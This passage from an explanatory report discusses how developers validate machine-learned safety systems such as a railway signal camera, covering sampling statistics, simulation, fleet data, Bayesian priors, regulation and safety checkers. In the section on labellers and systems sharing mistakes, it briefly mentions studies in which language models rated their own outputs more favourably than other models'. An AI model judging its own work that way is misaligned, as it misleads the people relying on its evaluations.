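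Suppose dense fog surrounds 1 signal in 1,000, and the tester puts it into half of 10,000 simulated encounters. Each failure in fog then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a failure. If the camera fails 50 times in fog and never in clear weather, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. With fog at its real frequency, only about ten of the 10,000 encounters would be in fog, and the tester would probably see no failure.

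The result depends on two assumptions that cannot be checked in the simulator. If dense fog is twice as common as assumed, the true figure is about twice as high. If simulated fog hides the lamp less than real fog does, the camera may fail far more often on the line than in the test.

Since about 2025, developers have also used world models, which are networks that learn from video how scenes develop and can generate new ones. Abbaspour and colleagues cite OpenAI's Sora 2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos as examples, and describe such models as learned simulators in which vehicles can rehearse possible events. A world model can produce varied scenes without anyone building them by hand. But it also learns from a training sample, and if few of the videos in that sample show snow sticking to a signal, the snowy signals it generates may look wrong.

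Reis and colleagues rate both simulation and generative models as poor at covering rare events, and real recordings as somewhat better, though limited. This seems to contradict the usual argument for simulation, but the two views are compatible if we separate rare events that developers know about from those they do not. A simulator can produce a thousand versions of a child stepping out from behind a van, but only if someone thinks to simulate that event. Real traffic also contains events that nobody would have thought of. Reis and colleagues also rate generated data as poor in accuracy and simulated data as limited, and conclude that real recordings remain indispensable for training and validation.

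Simulated results can still reduce the number of real tests if developers measure how well the two agree. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, replay real drives in a simulator, so that n drives have both a real and a simulated result. They add k drives with only a simulated result, and combine them much as prediction-powered inference combines human and machine labels. The variance of the estimate, compared with using the n real results alone, falls to

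1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. If simulated runs are plentiful and the correlation is 0.9, the variance falls to 19%, so 190 real drives are about as precise as 1,000 without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 75%, and the developers still need 750. Luo and colleagues therefore also train a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one, which raises the correlation but uses up some of the paired drives.

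Luo and colleagues estimate averages and say that the rarest outcomes need separate attention. If the paired drives contain no real failure, the developers cannot measure whether simulated failures coincide with real ones. Even for averages, the intervals can be too narrow. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) tested the same kind of estimate on robots, using one simulator setting in place of reality so that the true answer was known, and found that the intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulated runs grew.

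Simulated data need no machine labeller, but the training and validation data can still share a fault. If developers use the same generator for both, the camera learns how that generator draws snow and then passes a test that contains the same simulated snow.

### Recordings from vehicles in service

Vehicles in ordinary service encounter rare situations that nobody has to stage. If 1 signal in 10,000 is half covered by snow, and each of 1,000 trains passes 280 signals a day, the fleet passes an average of 28 half-covered signals a day over the year. Road fleets are far larger. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026.

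Nobody can store or label all of this, so software in the vehicle selects what to record. Reis and colleagues describe several kinds of trigger. Some follow a fixed rule, such as recording when the vehicle decelerates suddenly. Others detect content, such as a particular object or a scene that matches a written description. Error-based triggers respond when something differs from what the software predicted. One example is "shadow mode", in which a system makes driving decisions without controlling the vehicle, so that developers can compare them with what the driver did. Other triggers compare a scene with the existing dataset and keep it if it is unusual.

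For the signal camera, shadow mode would mean recording whenever the camera reports green and the driver brakes for a red. The driver's braking provides a provisional label without extra work, and people need to review only the conflicts. This trigger misses every signal that both the driver and the camera misread. It also misses camera errors that the driver's actions don't reveal, for example when the train is already stopping at a station. A trigger based on the camera's uncertainty would miss its confident mistakes, as active learning does.

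Triggered recordings are useful for training, but they do not show how common failures are. For validation, the vehicles also need to record at random. If the 1,000 trains kept a random 1 in 1,000 encounters, they would collect about 100,000 a year in their real proportions, though many would show the same signals. People could label some of these to find failures the triggers miss.

### Comparing the methods

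In the table, α stands for the limit on the failure probability, and the human-labelled samples are for 95% confidence with no failures found.

| Method | Useful for | Labour saved | Assumption added | Human-labelled sample still required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labelling | Mainly training | 1,500 human labels gave 14,000 machine labels for film reviews; 20,000 gave at most 32,000 for photographs | The people who check the labels are right | A random check, about 3,000 labels for an error limit of 1 in 1,000 |
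| Active learning | Training | Seven labels instead of 200 in an ideal case; possibly none with noisy data | The model's uncertainty shows which labels are useful | A separate random sample for the final test |
| Active testing | Estimating a failure rate | 2,000 labels worth 8,600 in the example | Every case has a known chance of selection | About 3/α confident cases to prove that failures are rare |
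| Prediction-powered inference | Estimating a failure rate | At most half, if the judge is no more accurate than the system | Human-labelled and machine-labelled cases come from the same source | A random sample, about 3/α to prove that failures are rare |
| Simulated and generated data | Training, and estimating averages | 190 real drives instead of 1,000 if the correlation is 0.9 | Simulated results agree with real ones | Real tests paired with simulated ones |
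| Fleet recordings | Training; validation if random | Little extra driving | The triggers respond to the cases that matter | Labels for the recordings, including random ones |

### When the labeller and the system make the same mistakes

A machine labeller can make the same mistakes as the system under test more easily than a person can, because developers may build the labeller and the system from the same pre-trained model or train both on the same recordings. Dorner and colleagues cite research showing that different image classifiers tend to give very similar answers, and other studies in which language models rated their own outputs more favourably than other models' outputs.

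They also prove that a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge reads 990 of 1,000 signals correctly. The old camera gives the same readings, including the ten wrong ones, so it scores 100%. A new camera reads those 990 signals correctly and eight more. It disagrees with the judge only on those eight, so it scores 99.2%. Developers relying on these scores would reject the new camera, even though it makes eight fewer mistakes.

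Human labels on a random selection of cases can reveal this, provided that people also label cases where the machine and the camera agree. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for a judge's errors may not hold equally well for different models, so developers may need fresh human labels for each new version of the camera.

It also helps if the labeller has information that the camera lacks. A program that reads each signal from a few metres away is less likely to misread it because of distance or fog, but low sun could still affect both the program and the camera. The railway's signalling log does not depend on a picture. It can still be wrong, for example if its clock runs two seconds ahead of the camera's, or if it shows red while the lamp is broken and dark. But glare on the lens causes neither error, so if the camera mistook red for green in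 low sun, its reading would differ from the log and the test would record a failure.

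## Assumptions and proofs in place of more data

Even with these labour-saving methods, people have to check about 3/α cases to prove that failures are rare. Developers can check fewer only if they have knowledge that does not come from the sample. Engineers disagree about whether anyone can have such knowledge about a learned system.

### Statistics or a model

Wiesbrock argues that only statistics can show whether a learned system is good enough. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a wrong answer to a line of code and fix that line, but nobody knows which parameters of a network to correct. People who look for wrong answers will also always find some, such as a panda that a network classified as a gibbon. A single wrong answer is therefore no reason to reject the system. The customer wants a promise about how often the system will be right, such as 99.9% of the time in the target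 environment, and testing that promise requires a representative sample. Wiesbrock objects that many other test methods have no rule for when to stop testing or when to reject a system. One of them measures how many of the network's internal units the tests have activated, which does not show how often the network fails.

Braband thinks that high safety levels cannot be reached without a model of how the data arise. Braband and Schäbe cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who with Dana Mackenzie called for "a model of the process that generates the data". Safety engineers already use such models in other fields. For data transmission, they assume that each bit of a message flips with the same probability, independently of the others. Under this model, a 32-bit check code lets through about one in 4.3 billion completely scrambled messages. Showing this by testing alone would take about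 13 billion messages. Braband concedes that such models never hold exactly. But standards specify when engineers may use them and with which numbers, so that comparable applications get comparable results, and no such rules exist yet for learned systems.

Wiesbrock's conclusion is too strong. A trained network is a fixed formula, and Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, note that software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. Only the choice of the next picture is random. In principle, it is therefore possible to prove what the network outputs for a whole set of pictures, but judging whether those outputs are right still requires labels or a model of the data.

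### The Siemens competition

Braband and Schäbe ended their 2020 paper with a challenge. Someone is given points on a plane, divided into two classes, and has to build a classifier for a safety function. What assumptions, checkable in practice, would let that person write a safety argument that meets a recognised standard? If nobody could write such an argument, they wrote, at least some kinds of AI would be unusable for safety.

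Siemens Mobility set students a very similar task in a competition that ran from February to July 2021. Each point had two coordinates and a colour, red for stop or green for go, and the dangerous error was to call a red point green. The organisers generated the points themselves, which let them remove most of the usual difficulties. Every label was correct, the points were independent draws from a distribution that did not change, and some boundary separated the colours perfectly. The target was at most one dangerous error in 1,000.

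Teams of up to three students received three datasets. Braband's account of the competition gives the datasets' sizes as 1,000 to 50,000 points in its German text and 1,000 to 10,000 in its English text. Each team submitted a model, an estimate of its error rate and a safety argument, which at least three experts judged. The organisers then sent out new points without colours to test the estimates.

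Teams from 18 universities in 15 countries submitted 32 entries, which together used almost every known type of model. No team gave a theoretical argument that met the target. In more than half of the cases, the model did worse on the new points than the team had forecast. Only a few teams met the target in practice or came close, and some of those did so by stopping the train at far too many green signals. Neural networks had no clear advantage over older methods.

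Braband says his explanations are partly speculation. Almost all the teams avoided extra assumptions. In one dataset the points looked evenly spread, and the teams could have tested this useful assumption. Some teams did not even use the fact that the colours were separable. The organisers had left the confidence level open, and many teams chose one well above 95%, which made their estimates worse. Braband also points to the square-root term in the classical bounds. He concludes that meeting high safety requirements looks hopeless without further assumptions.

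The square-root term explains why many of the arguments were weak, but the target can still be met. With 10,000 test points, a common bound of this kind allows for an error of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, twelve times the target, even if the model gets every point right. The zero-failure bound requires only 2,995 red points not used in development for 95% confidence, or 9,206 for 99.99%. If about half the points were red, a dataset of 10,000 had enough for the 95% test.

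Larger samples alone would probably have been enough, because the organisers could generate as many points as they liked, even the 3 billion needed for a limit of one in a billion. More training points would also have improved the models. If 10,000 points are scattered uniformly at random along a line and a single boundary separates the colours, the average gap between the nearest red and the nearest green is 1/5,000 of the line. A curved boundary on a plane takes more points, but adding points still narrows the gap. The competition therefore shows that people often get the safety argument wrong, but it is weaker evidence on whether a valid one exists.

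The wrong forecasts are more worrying than the missed target. If 32 teams each state a valid upper limit at 95% confidence, one or two of the limits should turn out too low, but more than half were. Some teams may have given best guesses, which are too low about half the time. But Braband reports that many estimates came from confidence intervals, and that teams were often careless about assumptions such as independence. A team that calculates its interval from data points it already used to choose its model will usually get a limit that is too low.

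A railway cannot produce billions of real examples of signals in snow. It can test less only if it has other information, such as how often it snows, what the software does with certain inputs, or how well similar systems have performed.

### Failure rates for each condition

Zhao and colleagues write the overall failure probability as a sum over conditions:

p = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_kw_k

Here p₁ is the failure probability in the first condition, such as snow, and w₁ is that condition's share of all encounters. The testers with the dog and cat pictures used the same sum to correct their results. It also shows how to plan a test without failures. To show at 95% confidence that p is below a limit α, developers need about

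3w/α

cases from each condition, where w is that condition's share. A camera that fails more often than the limit then has less than a 5% chance of passing, however its failures are spread over the conditions.

If the limit on the average failure probability is 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 signals appears in snow, the developers need 30 signals in snow and 29,970 in other weather. A random sample would need about the same total, so the developers save filming only when the conditions change. If the railway wants to use the camera on a line with ten times as much snow, it needs 300 signals in snow, so the developers film 270 more instead of starting again with 30,000. The original 30 snowy signals are enough only for a limit on the average, because the failure probability in snow could still be almost 10%.

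The safety claim now depends on the shares being right and on the camera failing in snow as often on the new line as on the old one. Developers can check the shares against weather records and timetables, and the failure rate by comparing the camera's results in light and heavy snow. Shares can also change over time, for instance because of new roads and roadworks, which Zhao and colleagues list as an open problem.

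The sum also has to include use outside the operating domain. Kläs and colleagues consider a car that recognises stop signs and is meant only for public streets in Germany. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign the sign. Nobody can test all such cases, so they assume that the system always fails there:

p ≤ p(test) × (1 − p(outside)) + p(outside)

Here p(test) is the upper limit from the test, and p(outside) is the share of use outside the domain. In the example, the target is 0.002 and p(outside) is 0.0005, so the test must show a limit of about 0.0015. With 100,000 pictures of stop signs and 99.99% confidence, the system may then miss only about 105 signs instead of 148.

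To meet a target of one in a billion, the car would have to be outside its domain less than once in a billion encounters. If it were outside more often, no amount of testing inside the domain could compensate. Kläs and colleagues estimate this probability, p(outside), from the fleet's recorded locations, the rate at which signs have changed and cautious expert judgement. The probability rises over time, so a test result that was good enough at launch may not be a few years later.

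### Proving part of the input space safe

If someone proves that a system never fails in a certain condition, that condition drops out of the sum and needs no tests. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate what this saves. For a limit of one in a billion, a proof that covers everything except a share w of the inputs reduces the usual 3 billion runs to

3w/α

which is 3 million runs if w is 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 if w is one in a million. If w is itself below one in a billion, no runs are needed.

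One tool divides a program's possible inputs into regions. For each region, a solver tries to prove that every input takes the same path through the program and that the result is always correct. Where the solver can't reach an answer, the tool runs the program on random inputs from that region. In one example, a small safety monitor always works for inputs below 50. Larger inputs make up 0.57% of use, and the monitor's response to them depends on a condition that may be too hard for the solver. Once the solver has proved that the monitor handles the smaller inputs correctly, each test among the larger ones is worth about 176 tests drawn from all inputs.

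Ray and Thakkar tried the tool on 126 ordinary programs from a public collection. It found the exact rate for 59 of them, compared with 51 when it used proofs alone. Plain sampling still gave the narrower interval on 62 of the 126. The figure of 3 million runs comes from a calculation, not from these experiments.

None of the programs was a neural network. Their inputs were whole numbers from small ranges, whereas the signal camera's input is a list of 30,000 colour values. Proving that the camera reads every red signal correctly would also require an exact definition of which lists show a red signal, and with that definition the developers could have written the rule by hand. In the Siemens competition, someone could have proved that a network answers "red" everywhere in some rectangle of the plane. To conclude that those answers are right, they would have had to assume that the rectangle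 contains no green points. That is an assumption about how the data arise, the kind Braband asks for.

The method also assumes that the developers know exactly how often each input occurs. If the unproved region makes up 2 in 1,000 encounters instead of 1, the failure probability may be twice the stated limit. Ray and Thakkar leave uncertain frequencies to future work. The developers can check the unproved region's frequency with fairly little effort by recording random encounters and counting how many fall in that region, which needs no labels.

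The saving is smaller for physical systems. Ray and Thakkar's tool can generate inputs directly in the unproved region, but a railway has to wait for such inputs to occur. If 1 encounter in 1,000 falls in that region, collecting 3 million of them takes 3 billion encounters in total, as many as without the proof. The proof would then reduce the labelling but not the driving, unless the railway can stage or simulate the unproved cases.

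### Conservative prior beliefs

Assessors usually know something about a system before its final test, such as how carefully its makers worked. With Bayesian statistics, they can express this knowledge as a probability, called a prior belief, and update it with the test results.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use such a belief to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software after only about a thousand test flights. Write f for the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and q for the chance of failure per flight if it does. Then

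chance of n flights without failure = f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

This chance never falls below f, however large n becomes. An assessor who is 99% sure that the software has no faults can therefore be at least 99% sure that it will never fail. To protect the public in case there are faults, Rushby and colleagues suggest predicting only the first six months with a small fleet, then using that record to justify the next six months with a larger one.

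Nobody can reasonably believe that a learned camera has no faults. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore use a weaker belief, that the system has met an engineering goal ε stricter than the limit α. The assessor states only a confidence b that the failure probability is at most ε. Many prior distributions fit this statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable one. For a test without failures, it puts all of b exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit. To reach a final confidence c, the assessor then needs about

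n = ln( c(1 − b) / ((1 − c)b) ) / (α − ε)

cases without a failure.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues set the limit for driverless cars at the death rate of human drivers and the goal at a hundredth of that. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they meet the limit, instead of the usual 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

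If the signal camera has a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000, the zero-failure bound requires 2,995 cases. The formula requires about 755 if the assessor's prior confidence that the camera meets the goal is 90%, about 2,970 if it is 50%, and about 5,190 if it is 10%. At 95% it requires none, so the assessor would accept the camera without any test, and the safety claim would depend entirely on the prior belief. No amount of testing can support a limit below the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below the goal the failure probability might be.

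A single failure during the test greatly increases the number of cases needed. The calculation then also needs a lowest possible failure probability, which for the camera might be 1 in 10 million. If the camera misreads one signal, the assessor who was 90% sure needs about 10,000 cases, more than twice the 4,742 that the usual method requires. Under the least favourable belief, a camera that met the goal would now be expected almost never to fail, so the failure counts heavily against it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports a similar effect for cars. After 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

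The prior belief is hard to justify. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) mentions knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes as a source. To show with 95% confidence that nine in ten comparable cameras meet the goal, developers would need 29 earlier ones that all met it. Confirming a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases per camera. Zhao, Robu and colleagues propose basing the belief mainly on simple conventional safety functions that sit beside the learned ones and that engineers can verify in the usual way.

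The formula also assumes independent tests. If successes tend to come in runs, even an unreliable system can produce a long series without a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated, further successes eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence under some prior beliefs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines prior beliefs under which allowing for dependence makes little difference. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that small departures from independence can have a large effect, and that a belief that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

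Incomplete records can also make a cautious calculation unsafe. Suppose a log records four camera errors in 50,000 readings but not whether the camera took red for green or green for red. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that claims based on such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor uses the total cautiously. Developers can avoid this problem by recording the type of every error from the start.

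### Explanations of a network's decisions

Understanding how a network decides could also reduce the need for data. Some explanation methods mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. Suppose the signals on one line always have the red lamp at the top, and the camera has learned to report red whenever the top lamp is lit. It would read every signal on that line correctly, so a validation sample from the same line would not reveal the problem. If the marked pictures showed that the camera relies on the lamp's position, the developers would know to test it on signals with other layouts.

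Such pictures are much better at revealing a bad rule than at confirming a good one. Each one explains a single decision. A mark on the lamp shows where the important pixels are, but the camera may be responding to their colour or only to their brightness. The method may also mark the wrong pixels. Wiesbrock accepts that explanation methods provide evidence about a system's reliability, but objects that they set no standard for a system to meet in its domain.

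An assessor could use explanations to adjust the prior belief that a camera meets the goal. Suppose the explanations look sensible for 90% of cameras that meet the goal and for 60% of those that do not. An assessor who was 50% sure that a camera meets the goal should be 60% sure after seeing sensible explanations. By the formula above, the test then takes about 2,560 cases instead of 2,970. Even this small saving depends on knowing the 90% and 60% figures, and to measure them, someone would have to compare the explanations of many cameras whose failure rates are already known from large tests.

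## What regulators require and how four industries cope

Regulators have written, or are still writing, detailed requirements for the quality of training and test data, but they leave the size of the samples to the developer. An assessor therefore cannot use any of the main rules about data to decide whether 30,000 test signals are enough. Older functional safety standards set numerical limits on how often a function may fail, but developers have to work out how many cases would show that they have met the limit.

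### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 10 sets the data requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include the safety components of many regulated products. Its current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also consider where and in what setting the system will work, assess how much data they need, and identify gaps. The Act uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense, for tuning, and defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation.

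Article 10 doesn't specify how representative a dataset must be, or whether it should be a miniature of the operating domain or aim for coverage. It also allows several datasets to meet the criteria in combination. Developers of the signal camera could put all their snowy pictures into the training sample and argue that the training and testing samples together cover snow. That may satisfy the wording, but the test would provide no evidence of how the camera performs in snow. A statistical proof needs a testing sample that is representative on its own.

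These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, gives the earlier dates as August 2026 and August 2027 and cites late technical standards as the primary reason for the first delay.

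One of the missing standards, prEN 18284, defines how to measure the representativeness, completeness and correctness of datasets, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists it as still in development in July 2026. EN 18286, a standard on quality management, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its official recognition to 14 October 2026. However, EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so it gives little help in deciding how many signals to film.

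Makers of trains, cars and aircraft do not have to follow Article 10 directly. The Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex, and only a handful of its articles apply to products covered by Section B, which includes the laws on railways, motor vehicles and civil aviation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules for AI safety components. Medical device law is in Section A, so device makers will have to follow Article 10, except where the Commission finds that this law already gives equivalent protection.

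### What the FDA asks for

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, including that training data should be independent of test data. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 explains how manufacturers can show this. Test data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the development data, and manufacturers should describe how they kept it away from the developers. The agency recommends that labellers work without knowing one another's answers. Developers may clean the training data, but they should process the test data only as the finished device will process real data. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to justify leaving unclear cases out of the test.

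The guidance recommends that manufacturers state the size of each dataset but sets no minimum. It comes closest in an example, where at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for validating a device. Three sites are much better than one, since images from different hospitals can differ subtly. But if each hospital counts as one independent unit, good results at all three show only, with 95% confidence, that the device does badly in fewer than 63% of hospitals. Testing thousands of patients at the same three hospitals would not change that figure.

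FDA guidance is not binding, and this document is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

### Standards for cars, trains and aircraft

For road vehicles, the main document on AI is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes its four phases, in which developers choose an AI approach, specify and collect the data, analyse the safety of the AI, and verify and validate the system. Each phase produces evidence for a safety argument, but the specification does not set the AI's safety requirements.

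Railway engineers have less guidance. Zeller and Schnitzer write that IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50126 do not yet cover learned models, and that EN 50716, another railway standard, discusses the difficulties of such models only in general terms in an annex. An international specification on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

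In aviation, EASA sets no numerical thresholds for how complete or representative data must be. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint group to write a standard for machine-learned aircraft systems, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

It makes sense not to fix a sample size in a general rule, because the number needed depends on the permitted failure rate, what counts as an independent unit and how many conditions need their own count, all of which vary between products. But without a fixed size, a developer can meet every data requirement, document it well, and still have far too few cases to support the claimed safety level.

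### A driverless regional train

The German research project safe.trAIn tried to write a safety argument for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles with machine learning. Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens describe how the project built it. The team started from a list of some twenty known weaknesses of AI systems, such as wrong labels, poor robustness and an incomplete description of the operating domain. Engineers then defined what each weakness meant for this train. Fog and heavy rain, for example, matter a great deal on a railway line but hardly at all for a vehicle inside a factory. Finally, they set checkable requirements, with numerical thresholds where possible, and collected the evidence at the right stage of development.

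The argument depended heavily on the data. Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods sufficient to deal with bias, inaccurate labels, insufficient representation and bad splits between samples. Software can produce much of the evidence automatically, but experts still have to interpret some of it, such as the three-dimensional histograms one tool produces.

The project could not show that the system was reliable in corner cases, the rare and difficult situations within the operating domain. Zeller and Schnitzer write that this would require a method for finding such cases and a way for the train to detect, in service, a situation absent from the training data. The project also could not show that synthetic data were close enough to real data, and it did not address how to handle the system's uncertainty.

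Developers turn to synthetic data because they have too few real recordings of rare corner cases, and if they cannot show that the synthetic data are realistic, the shortage remains. The thresholds are also a weak point. Zeller and Schnitzer say that it may be unclear how a particular weakness affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to judge what value is good enough. A dataset can pass every such check without anyone knowing whether the train overlooks one obstacle in a thousand or one in a million. The argument also depends on the list of weaknesses being complete, and Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists come with no claim of completeness.

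The project's safety case was an example with a limited scope. It is useful for organising the evidence, but it does not replace the failure rate that a SIL requires.

### An eye test and its 900 patients

Medicine uses machine-learned systems every day, partly because it accepts much higher error rates. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A clinic without an eye specialist can use it to decide which patients to refer to one.

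The test sample came from a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites in the United States. The developers froze the system before the trial. Experts at a separate reading centre labelled the patients' disease from a different, more extensive set of photographs and scans than the system received. The researchers could analyse results for 819 patients, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The system found 173 of these (87.4%) and correctly ruled out more than mild disease in 556 of the other 621 (89.5%).

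The system therefore missed about one diseased patient in eight, which would exceed even the SIL 1 limit of 0.1 per demand. To show a miss rate below the SIL 4 limit of 1 in 10,000, the researchers would have needed 29,956 patients with the disease and no misses among them. At the trial's disease rate, that would have meant examining about 124,000 people.

The looser requirement makes sense for screening because many people with diabetes do not have their eyes checked regularly. The disease also usually develops slowly, and a patient with a negative result should be tested again after a year, so the next test may catch what the first one missed. There is no comparable chance to correct the error when a train passes a red signal.

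A device can also be accurate on a good test sample and still do little for patients, for example if those it refers never get an appointment. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports a study that found evaluations of patient outcomes for only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices.

### Sharing out the permitted failure rate

A system with a strict limit on dangerous failures has to divide that limit among its parts. Schäbe and Shubinsky explain that in conventional safety systems, the hardware has a permitted rate of random failures, while engineers may disregard software faults if they followed the development rules for the safety level. A learned system can also fail dangerously by making a wrong decision. Schäbe and Shubinsky propose allotting part of the permitted rate to wrong decisions and using better hardware to keep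 the total the same.

Braband and Schäbe's SIL 1 example, with its limit of 0.1 per demand, shows how this works:

0.1 (whole system) = 0.05 (hardware) + 0.05 (learned part)

The learned part may then fail in at most 5% of cases, which takes 59 independent cases without a failure to show at 95% confidence. If the engineers buy better hardware that fails in at most 1% of cases, the learned part may use the remaining 0.09, and 32 cases are enough. In general, if the learned part gets a share s of a small limit α, the developers need about

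3/(sα)

cases. Even if the hardware were perfect and s were 1, they would still need 3/α. For the SIL 4 limit of 1 in 10,000, an equal split takes about 59,900 cases. Hardware that uses only 1% of the limit reduces this to about 30,300, so making the hardware fifty times more reliable saves about half of the testing.

That may be worth the money, but it cannot make a sample of billions feasible. The two failure rates also differ in kind, because hardware usually fails at random moments, whereas a camera may misread the same signal every evening when the sun is low. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 could mean that one signal in 10,000 is always misread. The average would be within its limit, but every train that approached that signal when it was red would be in danger.

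### A simple checker

Another approach is to let the learned part make mistakes and add a simpler device that blocks the dangerous ones. Let p be the probability that the learned part gives a dangerous output, and m the share of those outputs that the checker lets through. The system then fails dangerously with probability

p × m

If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the checker lets through at most 1 dangerous output in 100, the learned part can fail in up to 1 case in 100 and still meet the limit. Showing that it fails no more often than that takes 299 cases instead of 29,956.

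The developers also have to show that m is as small as they claim. To do this by testing, they need the checker to block 299 dangerous outputs out of 299. A camera that fails once in 100 signals produces that many in about 29,900 encounters, almost exactly the number they hoped to avoid. A checker therefore reduces testing only if engineers can show that it is reliable in another way, for example by analysing a short program line by line or by feeding it deliberately wrong outputs. The second method requires care because artificial errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

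In *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024) apply this idea to a shunting locomotive, which moves wagons around a yard at low speed. They say automatic train operation typically requires SIL 2, which would take 3 to 30 million hours of direct testing to confirm. Their design combines machine vision, conventional train protection and a driver.

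The existing signalling equipment in the cab has a single channel, which limits it to SIL 2. A separate safety device acts as a virtual second channel by comparing how the equipment's program runs with reference patterns. Engineers can then use the monitored equipment to check the vision system, since both deal with the same shunting signals. The design also compares the output of the onboard cameras with that of cameras beside the track.

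Shubinsky and colleagues calculate that these measures raise the locomotive's control system from SIL 2 to SIL 3 for more than a quarter of its average time to failure, and triple the average time it runs before a fault forces it to stop for safety reasons. These figures come from a mathematical model, not from years of operation, and experts may have to estimate some of the inputs. The researchers add that machine vision brings a lot of extra hardware, which makes the locomotive less dependable unless the designers compensate.

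A more fundamental objection is that a checker good enough to catch every error may make the learned part unnecessary. To block every wrong "green", the checker has to determine when the signal is red, and a device that can do this could drive the train without the camera. If the checker blocks everything it cannot confirm, it may be perfectly safe but stop the train at every second signal.

The objection is less convincing when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Planning a route through a busy yard is hard, but a checker only has to confirm that no part of the route is occupied. Checking the reading of a single lamp is no easier than making it, unless the checker has a better source of information, such as a radio message from the signalling system.

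ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, was designed around a huge table that lists the best advice for each situation. The table takes up so much memory that researchers trained small neural networks to imitate it. It supplies a correct label for every input, so nobody has to label anything by hand. But Bak and Tran (2022) analysed an early prototype of these networks and found situations in which a drone could collide with another aircraft even though it followed the networks' advice.

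Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed combining the networks with a safety net made of parts of the original table. Whether the learned parts are unnecessary, as the objection holds, then depends on how much memory the safety net needs. It has to store the parts of the table that cover situations where engineers can't prove that the networks agree with the table. If they can prove agreement almost nowhere, the aircraft has to carry nearly the whole table, and they may as well leave the networks out.

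### A narrower operating domain

Developers can also exclude conditions for which they have too little data. They could limit the signal camera to dry weather on one line and have a driver take over when it snows. If they have to test each condition separately, dropping five of ten conditions halves the number of cases. They also avoid waiting years to collect data on snow.

Narrowing the domain makes the cases easier to collect and is likely to make the camera more accurate, but the overall limit still requires 3/α cases because the formula does not contain the size of the domain. Someone also has to notice when the train leaves the domain. If the forecast misses snow and 1 encounter in 10,000 is snowy, those encounters alone could use up the whole SIL 4 limit.

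Waymo extended its domain in stages. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, a dry city with almost no snow. It then expanded to other cities, and in November 2025 it began taking public passengers on freeways. The company later paused the freeway rides because of the incidents in construction zones. Restricting the domain also let Waymo respond to a problem while keeping its cars on ordinary streets.

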